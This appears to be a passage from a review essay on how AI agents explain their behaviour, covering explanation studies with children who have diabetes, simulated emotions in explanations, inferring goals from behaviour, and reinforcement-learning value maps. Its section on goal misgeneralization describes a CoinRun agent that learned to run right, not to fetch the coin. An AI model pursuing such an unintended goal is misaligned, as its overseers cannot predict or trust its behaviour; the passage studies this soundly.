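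The domain-level account is false, since there were five bottles. Its wording follows the causes that Yan and colleagues list for the event "new stock ordered", which are a request for beer and the absence of beer. At the domain level, "the robot had no belief that beer was available" has become "no beer was available". The framework's consistency requirement would not prevent this, because it governs which events explain which others and not how people word them. The owner, who is most likely to notice the bottles, would get the account that hides the robot's mistake.

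The diabetes assistant should therefore display "Your last reading, at 1:15 p.m., was 4.6" instead of "Your glucose is 4.6". The first sentence is true whenever the agent has stored that reading, and it lets the child see that the information may be old.

In 2025 Yan and colleagues had not yet tested their tool with users, and their 2026 summary still leaves the domain level for future work. Such gaps are common. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) reviewed 105 studies of systems that explain themselves and found that most approaches remained conceptual, with no standard way to evaluate them.

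### Which explanations people prefer

Kaptein compared the two selection algorithms at a camp for children with type 1 diabetes. The analysis covered 19 children aged 8 to 11 and 19 parents of children at the camp. A small humanoid robot described nine things it had done to help the fictional Jimmy. For each action, it offered a goal-based and a belief-based explanation, and participants marked the one that better helped them understand.

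Both children and adults preferred goal-based explanations. The median child chose them for six of the nine actions, and the median adult for seven. The difference was statistically significant (p = .042). Kaptein suggests that adults like to know the objective of any instruction, or that the children were more motivated to see things from the robot's point of view, which makes beliefs easier to follow.

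The preference for goals is clearer than the difference between children and adults, which is one action in nine and only just passes the usual threshold for significance. The participants also sat in small groups that saw the actions in the same order, although Kaptein varied the order between groups and did not let people confer. All nine actions came from one tree in which the robot mostly teaches or cheers up a child, so other actions might have given a different result.

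Earlier studies had produced mixed results. Kaptein discusses a 2010 analysis by Maaike Harbers, Joost Broekens and colleagues, which covered two studies of firefighting and one of cooking. Firefighting experts preferred goal-based explanations, while laypeople preferred belief-based ones. Participants in the cooking study, which Broekens, Harbers and colleagues published the same year, preferred goal-based explanations. The researchers counted them as experts because they all knew how to cook. Families who live with diabetes are also experts in this sense, so the results from the camp fit the pattern. But expertise is only one possible reason, because the cooking and diabetes studies also differed from the firefighting ones in their subject and tasks. Kaptein proposes repeating the diabetes experiment with people who do not know the illness.

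A much larger study used ratings instead of a forced choice. In *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*, Kopecka, Such and Luck asked 468 people in the UK to rate the usefulness of explanations for 28 actions by a household robot. Each explanation cited a belief, a goal, or both, or merely restated the action. For example, the belief-based explanation for preparing a meal was that it was close to a usual mealtime. Each participant rated seven explanations of each type from 1 to 7, so the total for a type could range from 7 to 49.

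| Explanation | Median total |
|---|---|
| Goal and belief | 42 |
| Belief | 38 |
| Goal | 36 |
| Restatement of the action | 20 |

The combined explanations did significantly better than the rest, and the difference between beliefs and goals was not significant. This supports giving both, which a BDI agent can do with almost no extra work because it already has both. In the diabetes case, the message could be "Your last reading was 4.6, and I want to keep you from going low during football."

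Kopecka and colleagues also subtracted each person's score for the restatements from that person's other scores, to allow for a tendency to rate everything highly. Beliefs then scored significantly higher than goals. That result deserves little weight, because subtracting the same number from a person's belief and goal scores cannot change which of the two is higher. The new result probably comes from running the test on three types of explanation instead of four.

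People with a positive attitude towards the robot gave higher ratings to every type of explanation, including the restatements, which contain no reason. The ratings must therefore partly measure how much people like the robot. The participants also could not tell whether an explanation was true. Like the experiment with auditors and expert systems, the study measured how plausible or useful explanations seem, so a false belief in the robot's program could have scored just as high.

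Valuings have done well in two surveys. In the first, 109 people ranked five explanations of a choice of coffee. The two that ranked highest were one that combined a preference with beliefs and one that compared the options in concrete terms, such as "better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop". An explanation that gave the goal and the belief that made the action possible, "I wanted coffee; Ann was in her room", ranked lower. *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, by Winikoff and Sidorenko, reports the second survey, which was about a software personal assistant. Of the elements tested, valuings had the strongest association with a high ranking. The survey also found evidence that explanations with a single factor are too short. This agrees with the UK study and counts against using either of Kaptein's algorithms alone.

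People may prefer explanations that tell them something they could not have guessed, which would account for these results. It is obvious that a person fetching coffee wants coffee, but less obvious why they walked past a free machine to a shop. A layperson watching firefighters may know that they want to put out the fire but not know the facts that led them to choose one method. Experts can often see those facts for themselves but may be less sure which of several objectives a colleague is pursuing. This is only a guess, since none of the studies measured what the participants already knew. If it is right, the best explanation for the same piece of advice will change over time. A family that has just installed the diabetes assistant may want to know its goal, but after a month of warnings they may only want to see the reading.

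## Emotions as explanations

People explain what they do by citing emotions as well as beliefs and goals. A parent might say, "I rang the hospital because I was scared she was having a hypo", and the listener gets some idea from the word "scared" of how the situation looked to the parent. Kaptein's definition of a reason includes emotions, but few of the agents researchers have built cite them. An agent could truthfully say it was scared only if its program contains something that the word could describe.

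### Actions that beliefs and desires leave unexplained

The philosopher Sabine Döring argues that some actions make no sense without an emotion. Kaptein takes two kinds of case from her work. In the first, a person comes home and kicks a chair because of something that happened at the office. The kick serves no goal, but it makes sense once we know the person is angry. In the second, a person hurries across a street. The action is rational because the person wants to reach the other side, but the hurry makes more sense if a dangerous-looking stranger was staring and the person was afraid.

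Scarantino and Nielsen (2015), in *Voodoo dolls and angry lions*, describe Döring's theory that an emotion is a conscious state whose feeling, or affect, moves a person to act. She does not think this requires a desire. Nothing a mourner could do would undo the death, so grief supplies no goal, yet people still act out of grief.

Defenders of the belief-desire view, such as Michael Smith, reply that a widower who rolls around in his dead wife's clothes wants to roll around in them and believes that he can do so by doing just what he is doing. Smith admits that this explanation provides "very little illumination". Scarantino and Nielsen add that the same belief and desire would equally well explain a man who did this because of a fetish, without any grief. They also discuss a man who is enraged at a dog that attacked his daughter and keeps shooting it long after it is dead. A desire to kill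 the dog can't explain the later shots, because that desire would have ended when the dog died.

They are not satisfied with Döring's theory either, because many feelings, such as the feeling of air from a ceiling fan, do not move anyone to act. On their own account, an emotion is a tendency to act that takes priority over whatever else the person is doing and persists through interruptions.

The examples above are about people. A BDI agent acts only when an event triggers one of its plans, and somebody has to write those plans. The actions that most need an emotion to explain them, such as kicking a chair, will therefore rarely arise in the diabetes agent. Its advice to eat is more like the hurried crossing. The advice already makes sense given the agent's belief and goal, so mentioning an emotion would help only if it added something to them.

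### Three uses for a simulated emotion

*The Role of Emotion in Self-Explanations by Cognitive Agents* (Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues, 2018) introduced the name "emotion-aware explainable AI" for explanations that use emotions. It argues that an agent with simulated emotions could use them in three ways.

The program could explain the emotion itself. If the robot's avatar looks sad and a child asks why, the program can look up the belief and the desire from which it computed the sadness. This explanation can be as faithful as any in the previous section, because the belief and the desire produced the expression on the screen.

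The program could also use emotions to decide which beliefs and goals to mention. An agent may hold dozens of beliefs, and a strong emotion marks the ones that matter most to its goals. The explanation need not name the emotion. However, the strongest emotion may have nothing to do with the action. If the child has just passed a quiz when the diabetes agent advises eating, the agent's strongest emotion could be happiness about the quiz. The program would have to consider only emotions about the beliefs and goals that led to the advice.

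Finally, the system could put emotion words in the explanation, as in "I'm worried that you'll go low during football." This is the use people notice, and the only one a programmer can imitate without simulating any emotion.

### Computing an emotion from a belief and a desire

Psychologists have proposed many theories of how people's judgements of a situation lead to emotions, but most are hard to program. The most widely implemented one, the OCC model (named after Ortony, Clore and Collins), requires 12 kinds of judgement, including how much somebody deserved what happened, which a BDI agent has no data structure for. Kaptein therefore used Rainer Reisenzein's belief-desire theory of emotion, which derives emotions from beliefs and desires alone. The resulting framework, CAAF (Cognitive Affective Agent programming Framework), adds a store of emotions to an agent's beliefs and desires.

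Each belief in CAAF has a certainty c between 0 and 1, and each desire has a strength u between 0 and 1. When either changes, the program computes emotions about the proposition concerned. In this table, c is the new certainty and c₀ is the certainty before the change:

| Emotion | Arises when | Intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | c = 1 | u |
| Unhappiness | c = 0 | u |
| Hope | 0 < c < 1 | c × u |
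| Fear | 0 < c < 1 | (1 − c) × u |
| Relief | c = 1 | 1 − c₀ |
| Disappointment | c = 0 | c₀ |
| Surprise | c = 1 or c = 0 | 1 − c₀ or c₀ |

Every emotion except surprise also requires a desire, so u must be greater than 0.

Suppose the diabetes agent's goal is for the child to get through football without a hypo. The goal has a strength of 0.9, and the agent's certainty that it will be met is 0.6. The agent's hope is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and its fear is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. If the match ends without a hypo, the certainty rises to 1, and the agent's happiness is 0.9, its relief is 0.4 and its surprise is 0.4. If the child has a hypo, the agent's unhappiness is 0.9, and its disappointment and surprise are both 0.6.

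The formulas for relief and disappointment are odd because they leave out the strength of the desire. An agent that hardly cared about the match would be just as relieved as one that cared a great deal.

The intensities fade over time, at rates the programmer can set for each emotion. CAAF can also combine all emotions of one kind into a single level. For example, happiness of 0.7 about a new job, 0.6 about a new car and 0.3 about dinner gives an overall happiness of 0.76. The overall level is convenient for controlling a robot's face, but it is a poor explanation because it doesn't show what the agent is happy about. The separate emotions keep this information because CAAF stores each one with the proposition it concerns.

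Because its theory is so simple, CAAF can represent only the seven emotions in the table. It does not include gratitude or remorse, which would require further concepts such as norms. It also does not include anger, so it could not represent the state that explained the kicked chair.

### What a computed emotion adds

A user can work out the agent's hope and fear from its certainty and the strength of its desire, and vice versa. In the football example, hope and fear add up to 0.54 + 0.36 = 0.90, which is the strength of the desire, and hope divided by that total is 0.6, which is the certainty. The two emotions together therefore contain the same information as the belief and the desire, but either emotion alone contains less. For example, a hope of 0.54 could also come from a certainty of 0.9 and a desire of 0.6.

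Relief is different because it depends on the earlier certainty, which CAAF overwrites when the belief changes. "I'm relieved that you didn't go low" tells the child that the agent had been unsure, which its current belief and desire don't show. A time-stamped log of the agent's beliefs would also record this, but the emotion does so more compactly.

Fear can also be a useful summary of a goal and a belief. "I'm worried that you'll go low during football" conveys that the agent wants to prevent a hypo and thinks one is possible. The belief-based algorithm in the previous section would give only the glucose reading, and the goal-based one only the aim. A child will probably understand "worried" more easily than a certainty of 0.6.

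But this summary may not cite a cause of the advice. CAAF computes the emotions after it updates the beliefs and desires, and nothing in the basic framework uses them to choose an action. If a programmer deleted the emotions, the agent would still advise the child to eat. Its fear is like the warning light on an overheating engine, which may stop because of the heat but not because of the light.

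A BDI agent can run on beliefs that are either true or false, and Kaptein added degrees of certainty because emotions such as hope need them. An agent could therefore choose its plans without ever using the value of 0.6. If it then said it was "very worried", the word "very" would describe a number that had no effect on the advice.

Kaptein notes that a programmer could add a module that lets emotions guide decisions. Suppose the diabetes agent interrupts any quiz when its fear of a hypo rises above 0.30. With a desire of 0.9, a drop in certainty from 0.7 to 0.6 raises the fear from 0.27 to 0.36, and the quiz stops. "I stopped the quiz because I was worried" would then refer to a value that the program used. The fear would also be closer to an emotion in Scarantino and Nielsen's sense, because it would take priority over another activity, but it would still not be one in Döring's sense unless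 the agent was conscious.

*The Problem of Expressive Action* (2021) describes a "Redundancy Challenge" for human actions: if the emotion is enough to explain an action, an explanation in terms of reasons seems redundant. For an agent running the basic version of CAAF, the emotion is redundant instead, because the belief and the goal already account for the behaviour and the program calculates the emotion from them.

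Systems that learn their behaviour may have no stored beliefs or desires to put into these formulas. *Grounding Insight* (2026) proposes an artificial affect signal to make reinforcement-learning agents easier for people to understand. This raises the same question about faithfulness, since the agent's behaviour might not depend on the signal. Emotion representations inside language models come from training rather than from a formula someone wrote.

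### The same goal in emotional words

The explanations that children received in the PAL project did not use CAAF. The software randomly picked one of the learning goals that an activity served and put the usual stock phrases around the goal's description. In the "cognitive" style, the sentence might begin "I want you to learn how to recognise" high blood sugar. The "affective" style differed only in replacing "I want you to" with "It would make me happy if you".

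According to the belief-desire theory, these two openings mean nearly the same thing. An agent that wants something will be happy, to degree u, once it is certain that the thing has happened. A sentence like "It would make me happy if you learned this" is therefore true of any goal the agent has. In PAL, however, the robot's words were not based on any computed happiness, and its happiness would not have changed if the child had learned the lesson.

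Kaptein gives two reasons for not generating the wording from CAAF. Researchers needed to control the phrasing to compare the styles fairly, and nobody yet knew which of an agent's many simulated emotions to mention, or when. Both reasons are sensible, but the decision meant that the experiment tested emotional phrasing and could not show whether citing a computed emotion helps.

### How people explain a robot's behaviour

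One argument for emotional explanations is that people already use them for robots. Kaptein tested this with 547 people in the United States, recruited through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant watched a film in which somebody upsets Robin, a character who works in a museum or a health setting. A man, a woman or a humanoid Pepper robot played Robin. Robin responded in one of seven ways that psychologists distinguish for coping with distress, such as confronting the other person or accepting responsibility. The participants then typed an explanation of why Robin had responded that way.

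A program called LIWC scored the emotionality of each answer by counting emotion words. The mean score was 9.44 for the human actors and 7.37 for the robot. The difference was statistically significant but small (Cohen's d = 0.28, or just over a quarter of a standard deviation). About 28% of the explanations for the robot scored zero, compared with 21% for the humans, and 9% scored above 15, compared with 22% for the humans.

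Kaptein concludes that people use emotions to explain robot behaviour. The scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because LIWC counts emotion words regardless of whose emotions they describe. One participant wrote that Robin "was trying to calm down the customer and ensure he was happy". This scored 15.4, although "happy" describes the customer. Another answer, that Robin was programmed to respond this way to customers' frustrations, scored 14.3 but attributes no emotion to Robin.

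The story also mattered more than whether Robin was a robot. When Robin responded by trying to solve the problem, explanations averaged 9.10 in the museum and 3.89 in the health setting, a larger gap than the one between robots and humans. Kaptein chose distressing situations, reasoning that if people did not mention emotions there, they would be unlikely to mention them elsewhere. This is a good way to test whether people ever use emotions in explanations, but it gives little idea of how often they would do so when a robot does a routine task such as watering the plants.

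*The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (Kopecka and Such, 2025) provides newer and better evidence on everyday behaviour. The researchers showed 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three household robots: one that was little more than a machine with an arm, the small humanoid Nao, or one that looked almost exactly like a woman. Each person wrote the explanations they would expect from the robot for ten household actions, which produced 1,800 explanations. The researchers sorted these by hand and counted an explanation as emotional only if it referred to the robot's own feelings, as in "The robot was fed up of being inside."

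Most of the explanations implied that the robot had some mental capacity, and the proportion was higher for robots that looked more human. But these capacities were mainly perceiving, wanting and thinking, and people rarely mentioned feelings. Kopecka and Such asked what people would expect a robot to tell them, which is closer to the designer's problem than asking why a character in a film behaved as it did. For ordinary chores, at least, their results give designers little reason to add emotions.

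### A trial with children at home

*Evaluating Cognitive and Affective Intelligent Agent Explanations in a Long-Term Health-Support Application* (Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues, 2019) tested cognitive and affective explanations over a much longer period than most studies of explanation. For 2.5 to 3 months, 48 Dutch and Italian children with type 1 diabetes, aged 6 to 14, could use the PAL system at home as often as they liked. Each child alternated between the two styles and no explanation.

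The researchers counted how many quiz questions the children answered before they stopped, how often they asked for another tip about diabetes, and how often they followed the robot's suggestion for what to do next. The style of explanation had no significant effect on the first two. The children could also press a question mark to get an explanation, but only three did so in both styles, too few to compare.

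The suggestions produced the one surprising result:

| Explanation | Suggestions followed |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| Affective | 11% |
| Cognitive | 7% |

Only 15 children were included in this comparison. An overall test found that the type of explanation made a difference (p = .037), but no difference between pairs was significant after the threshold was corrected to .0167 for three comparisons. Comparing no explanation with the affective style gave p = .025, and comparing it with the cognitive style gave p = .045. The affective and cognitive styles did not differ significantly from each other (p = .624). When the researchers combined the two styles and compared them with no explanation, the result was p = .011.

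Kaptein suggests three possible reasons why children might follow fewer suggestions when the robot explains them:

- The explanation made the text longer, so the children did not read it and picked tasks more or less at random.
- They read that a task would teach them something, thought they already knew it, and chose another.
- The explanation made them stubborn, and they decided that they did not feel like practising.

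The first reason does not fit the numbers very well. The robot always suggested the top task in a list of four, so a child who picked at random would follow about a quarter of the suggestions. That is close to the 23% followed without explanations and well above the 7% and 11% followed with them. Random choice could account for the lower figures only if many children closed the list without choosing, which the researchers also counted as not following the suggestion.

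If the second reason is right, the explanations worked. A child who skips a lesson on hypos because she already understands them has used the information well, even though the experiment records this as lower motivation. The data don't show which reason is right. Kaptein recommends that future systems sometimes ask children why they chose a task.

The trial therefore offers no evidence that emotional phrasing motivates children more than plain phrasing, though with 15 children it could easily have missed a modest effect. Nevertheless, one of the propositions accompanying the dissertation is that robots "must be able to use emotion words in their explanations". Kaptein attributes this proposition to the thesis as a whole, but the trial does not support it, though the film study gives it some support.

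Explanations can also affect the listener's emotions, as they may have done by annoying the children. *Empathy in Explanation* (Collins, Chandra and colleagues, 2025) models how a doctor might tell patients why they have a disease, based partly on how prone each patient is to regret. The model predicted people's intuitions better than versions that ignored emotion. *Emotion-sensitive Explanation Model* (Schütze, Richter and Wrede, 2025) proposes that AI systems should adapt their explanations to the user's emotional state, which can interfere with understanding.

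Neither proposal requires the system to have emotions. A diabetes assistant could tell an anxious child that exercise lowered her glucose without mentioning that she had also skipped lunch. Both causes may be real, so the explanation could be faithful, but it would omit the cause she could most easily avoid next time. A parent might prefer the less comforting version that mentions lunch.

### Whether emotion words deceive

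"It would make me happy if you learned this" sounds like a statement about how the robot would feel. Wang (2024) points out in *The impact of expressing emotion within explainable AI in human-agent teamwork* that robots can mimic emotions without experiencing them, and that people who take the emotions as real may misinterpret what the robot does. The concern is greater for PAL because its youngest users were six.

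"Want" and "believe" are also borrowed from human psychology, which gives a designer some grounds for using emotion words too. But a BDI agent's goal does much of what we expect a want to do, such as persisting when a plan fails, and a child can see this happen. Nothing comparable would show the child that the robot was happy, particularly in PAL, where the sentence was a stock phrase.

If the program simulated the emotion, the word would be less arbitrary, but the objection would remain. Reisenzein himself holds that emotions have a "hedonic tone", meaning that having one feels a certain way. CAAF represents this tone by the combined level of each emotion, such as the overall happiness of 0.76. A program can use the number to make an avatar smile at the right time, but the formula gives no reason to think the program feels anything.

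"It would make me happy" also gives the child a new reason to cooperate, which is to please the robot, whereas "I want you to learn this" leaves open why learning it would be good. If the robot cannot be happy, the reason it gives is false, even if the lesson is medically valuable. The PAL trial found no sign that children responded to this pressure, since they followed few suggestions in either style.

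Wang's own experiment suggests that emotional explanations can affect trust in opposite directions. Participants worked with a software agent in a simulated search-and-rescue mission, and only one group's agent expressed emotions in its explanations. That group found the agent more likeable, lifelike and human. Higher ratings for likeability and lifelikeness were associated with more trust, but higher ratings for humanness were associated with less. Wang found that the emotions had no direct effect on team performance, although people sent more messages to the emotional agent and teams that communicated more did better.

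Designers can usually avoid the problem by having the robot state the belief and the goal that would produce the emotion. For example, it could say "You might go low during football, and I want to prevent that", which conveys the same information as CAAF's fear would, without suggesting that the robot is afraid. This is longer than "I'm worried about you", so children who ignore long messages might ignore it.

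## Inferring goals and beliefs from the behaviour of learned systems

A BDI agent can truthfully cite a goal because a programmer stored one in it. Training gives the diabetes network parameters but no labelled goals, so the central argument seems to rule out any faithful explanation of what the network "wants". But people predict one another well by ascribing beliefs and desires, without inspecting anyone's brain. If we can predict a machine's behaviour the same way, perhaps it has those beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters, however engineers built it.

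### Dennett's three stances

This objection comes from Daniel Dennett's account of the intentional stance. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, sets out the three strategies of prediction that Dennett distinguishes:

- The physical stance uses the laws of physics and the system's physical make-up. It applies to everything, but it is hopelessly laborious for a computer.
- The design stance uses knowledge of what the parts are for. Someone who wants to predict a chainsaw consults a diagram of its moving parts, not the physics of its metal.
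- The intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent that does what it ought to do, given its beliefs and desires.

Dennett's favourite example is a chess computer. Someone who assumes that it knows the rules and wants to win can rank the legal moves and expect it to choose one of the best few. Predicting its move from the program's code would take far longer. Dennett calls anything that people can usefully predict this way an intentional system, and he sees little point in asking whether its beliefs are literal or metaphorical.

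On this view, all three diabetes assistants may want to prevent a hypo. If engineers searched the network for a stored goal and found nothing, that would not refute the claim, because the claim is about a pattern in the behaviour. If this view is right, the central argument limits only explanations that cite a system's inner parts.

### Zerilli's defence of explanations that predict

Zerilli applies Dennett's idea to people who need to judge whether an automated decision was justified. He argues that an explanation is often enough for this if it cites something like beliefs and desires and tracks the system's behaviour well enough to predict it, even if it doesn't describe how the system computed the decision.

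Part of Zerilli's case is that we ask no more of people. When a council bans tall buildings, residents want to know the two or three considerations that persuaded most members, and scans of the members' brains would not help them. Human brains are as hard to follow as neural networks, so a stricter standard for machines in the same jobs needs a special reason. He also thinks the two features are valuable in themselves. The intentional structure keeps an explanation short enough to understand, and successful predictions show that the cited factors did influence the decision.

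His example is the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the photos. He restates this finding as the network's belief that snow indicates a wolf. Anyone who knows that snow is not part of a wolf can reject the decision without learning anything about the network's layers.

This is stronger than Wick and Thompson's defence of reconstructed arguments because it requires explanations to predict behaviour. In the case of the programmer who typed 50 instead of 5.0, a reconstructed argument about low glucose would predict that the assistant stays silent at a reading of 14, and a single test would show that it doesn't.

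Zerilli lists several cases in which an explanation of this kind is not enough:

- The explanation does not yet predict the system reliably.
- The system is so simple that its output hardly counts as a decision. People then reasonably expect a fuller account, which such systems can usually give.
- The reason is clear, but nobody knows what to make of it. For instance, a model may associate asthma with recovery from pneumonia. That association probably exists because hospitals treat asthmatic patients more aggressively, but other strange correlations have no known explanation, and then even a detailed account of the system may not settle whether to trust it.
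- Engineers want to repair, control or improve the system.

He also concedes that the goals of supervised models, which learn from labelled examples, are rather trivial. A program that assigns risk scores to prisoners has the goal of assigning risk scores, and citing that goal does little more than restate what the program does. Most of the explanation therefore has to come from its "beliefs", meaning the generalisations it learned.

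The weakness of this approach is that an explanation can predict a system's behaviour without identifying what the system relies on. Zerilli considers an explanation that cites race for the scores of a model that uses criminal history and age but not race. He calls the explanation somewhat misleading, but still valuable if it predicts the scores. If the diabetes network relies on the day being Tuesday, "it believes that sport is soon" will predict its advice for as long as football stays on Tuesdays. The explanation will fail if the school moves football to Thursday, which is when a family would need it.

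### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Zerilli describes explanation as planning in reverse. A planner starts with an objective and an environment and works out how to behave, while an explainer starts with the behaviour and infers the objective. More than one objective can fit the same behaviour.

Suppose a parent sees the assistant advise eating before football. The parent would naturally infer that it wants to prevent a hypo and believes that food raises glucose. The advice would be just as rational if the assistant wanted to cause a hypo and believed that food lowers glucose, or if it wanted to sell snacks and believed that worried families buy them.

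Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give the problem a mathematical form. They write about inferring human preferences, but the result covers any agent that may not be fully rational. A policy π specifies what the agent does in every situation. A reward function R assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a planner p turns a reward function into a policy. An explanation of the policy is a pair (p, R) for which

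p(R) = π

For any policy and any reward function, some planner satisfies this equation, because a planner can ignore the reward and output π regardless. The policy alone therefore rules out no reward function at all. Three explanations are always available:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces π whatever the reward.
- The agent wants to do exactly what it does. Its reward is 1 for each action that π selects and 0 for every other action, and its planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
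- The agent wants the opposite of what it does, and its planner always takes the worst action.

Any sensible explanation also has an opposite that fits the same behaviour. An agent that maximises a reward function R behaves identically to one that minimises −R. Similarly, behaviour alone can't distinguish an assistant that tries to prevent hypos and succeeds from one that tries to cause them but always chooses the worst possible means.

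Scientists usually handle such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Every pair that fits the behaviour contains enough information to produce π, so none can be much simpler than π. The three strange explanations can be built from π with only a few more instructions, so they are among the simplest available. The mirror image is about as simple as the original because it only adds two minus signs.

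The result assumes that the observer already knows the policy and the environment completely, so watching the agent for longer would not help. It also assumes a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation had the shortest name. The further claim that the sensible explanation is more complex than the strange ones is a conjecture, supported by argument but not proven.

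People often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what agents tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. Dennett's stance includes one such assumption, that the agent is rational, which rules out the assistant that always chooses the worst means. Ruling out the assistant that thinks food lowers glucose requires the further assumption that its beliefs are mostly true.

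Interventions can narrow the options further. To find out whether the assistant's goal is to prevent hypos or to sell snacks, an engineer could simulate a child who already has food in her bag. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, cite a proof by Amin and Singh that such experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal. The proof assumes that the agent sees everything relevant, pursues its goal optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments, and that the experimenter can design those environments. Arghal and colleagues think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for language model agents.

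A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent avoids most of this difficulty because its interpreter is the planner and its goals are stored separately, so an engineer can read each without inferring it from the other.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced a clear case of a mistaken goal in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. They rewarded it only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent became good at this, and anyone who said that it wanted the coin could have predicted its behaviour on many new levels.

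The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "It wants the coin" and "it wants to go right" had both fit the agent's behaviour throughout training, but only the second fit its behaviour after the coin was moved.

The agent could have been trying to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. To distinguish these goals, Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the character could pass through the end wall. The agent reached this wall 114 times and went through it every time, which supports the explanation that it was trying to move right.

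The training method used an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates were highest when the character was beside the wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to them. But the actor moved past the position that the critic rated highest, so an engineer who inferred the goal from the critic's estimates would have predicted the wrong behaviour, even though the critic had helped to train the actor.

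A success rate can hide this kind of failure. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) found that a standard trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The coin often lies on the agent's path, and the small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than from aiming for the coin.

More varied training can reduce this failure, which became much less common when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original result and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) used a training objective that concentrates on the situations where the agent falls furthest short of what it could have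 achieved. This made the failure rarer but did not always prevent it. Designers have to notice an ambiguity before they can vary the training to remove it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows more generally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals can produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere.

A follower of Dennett can reply that this experiment does not undermine the intentional stance, because the agent still behaved as if it had a goal. Langosco and colleagues' own definition supports the reply. It compares the probability of the agent's movements if it is pursuing a goal with their probability if it is a device following a fixed policy. In a small grid world, an agent that kept going to the old location of its target had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while one that got stuck had a probability of 0.07.

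The reply is fair, but it should not reassure the user much. A user taking the stance could identify the correct goal only after somebody had moved the coin. Before that, knowing how the agent was trained would have been a useful warning, because the coin was at the end of every training level.

### What reinforcement learning stores

Many reinforcement-learning agents learn a number for each action in each situation, called a Q-value. It estimates the total reward that will follow the action, usually with later rewards counting for less. After each step, the program adjusts the estimate:

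Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here, s is the situation, a the action, r the reward received and s′ the next situation. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets the size of the adjustment, and γ sets how much later rewards count. The agent then normally takes the action with the highest value.

Suppose the diabetes team trains a fourth assistant this way, in a simulator that gives 10 points for a completed match, 7 for a postponed match and −20 for a hypo. If an action leads to a completed match nine times in ten and to a hypo otherwise, its value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 (ignoring the discount for later rewards). An action that always leads to a postponed match is also worth 7. A parent would want to know about the possible outcomes, but the program keeps only the two values and discards the outcomes it used to calculate them.

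Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, prove that nobody can in general work out afterwards which outcomes an agent expected from its values alone. In their example, an agent can go up or down from the starting point, and the best continuation of either route earns 2. The value of the starting point is 2 whichever route the agent has learned to expect, so nobody can identify the route from that value.

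The theorem covers environments with more than one best policy. Someone with the full table of values and a simulator can often run the agent forward to see what will happen, but this may differ from what the agent learned to expect. For example, Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past games. It stopped drawing cards too early because its values reflected an exaggerated chance of exceeding 21. A simulation with a properly shuffled deck would not reveal that overestimate.

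Their remedy is to record the expected outcomes during training. Alongside the Q-values, the program keeps a "belief map" H, which counts how often the agent expects to visit each combination of situation and action. Whenever the program updates a Q-value, it updates the map in the same way:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α × (1ₛₐ + γ H(s′, a*) − H(s, a))

The term 1ₛₐ adds one visit to the current situation and action, and a* is the action with the highest value in the next situation. If both tables start at zero, multiplying each expected visit by its reward and summing always gives the Q-value exactly. For the risky action above, the map would contain 0.9 completed matches and 0.1 hypos.

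The agent doesn't use this map to choose its actions, so deleting it wouldn't change the agent's behaviour. But the map preserves what went into the numbers the agent does use, much like the record that XPLAIN kept while writing a program. The guarantee holds for tables, but not for deep networks, where a second network has to estimate the map. Yau and colleagues warn that a mistaken map could lead people to attribute the wrong intention to an agent or blame the wrong party for an accident.

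They call the mapped outcomes "intended", but the map also includes side effects. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a test for telling them apart. An agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to cause the same outcome. If a robot surgeon operates and the patient dies, the robot did not intend the death, because withholding surgery would not become just as good if it too were certain to kill the patient. Applying the test requires knowing what is good for the agent, so the test can clarify a goal but cannot discover one from behaviour alone.

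### Splitting the reward into types

Reward decomposition keeps a different part of the lost information. Designers often build a reward by adding several parts together. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, have the agent learn a separate Q-value for each part. With invented numbers, the fourth assistant might have these values for a child with a reading of 4.6:

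| Reward type | Advise eating | Stay silent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypos | −2 | −8 | +6 |
| Time playing | +9 | +7 | +2 |
| High glucose later | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| Interruptions | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Total** | **3** | **−2** | **+5** |

An ordinary agent would store only the totals. The differences show that advice to eat scores higher mainly because it prevents hypoglycaemia, although it also leads to some high glucose and interruptions.

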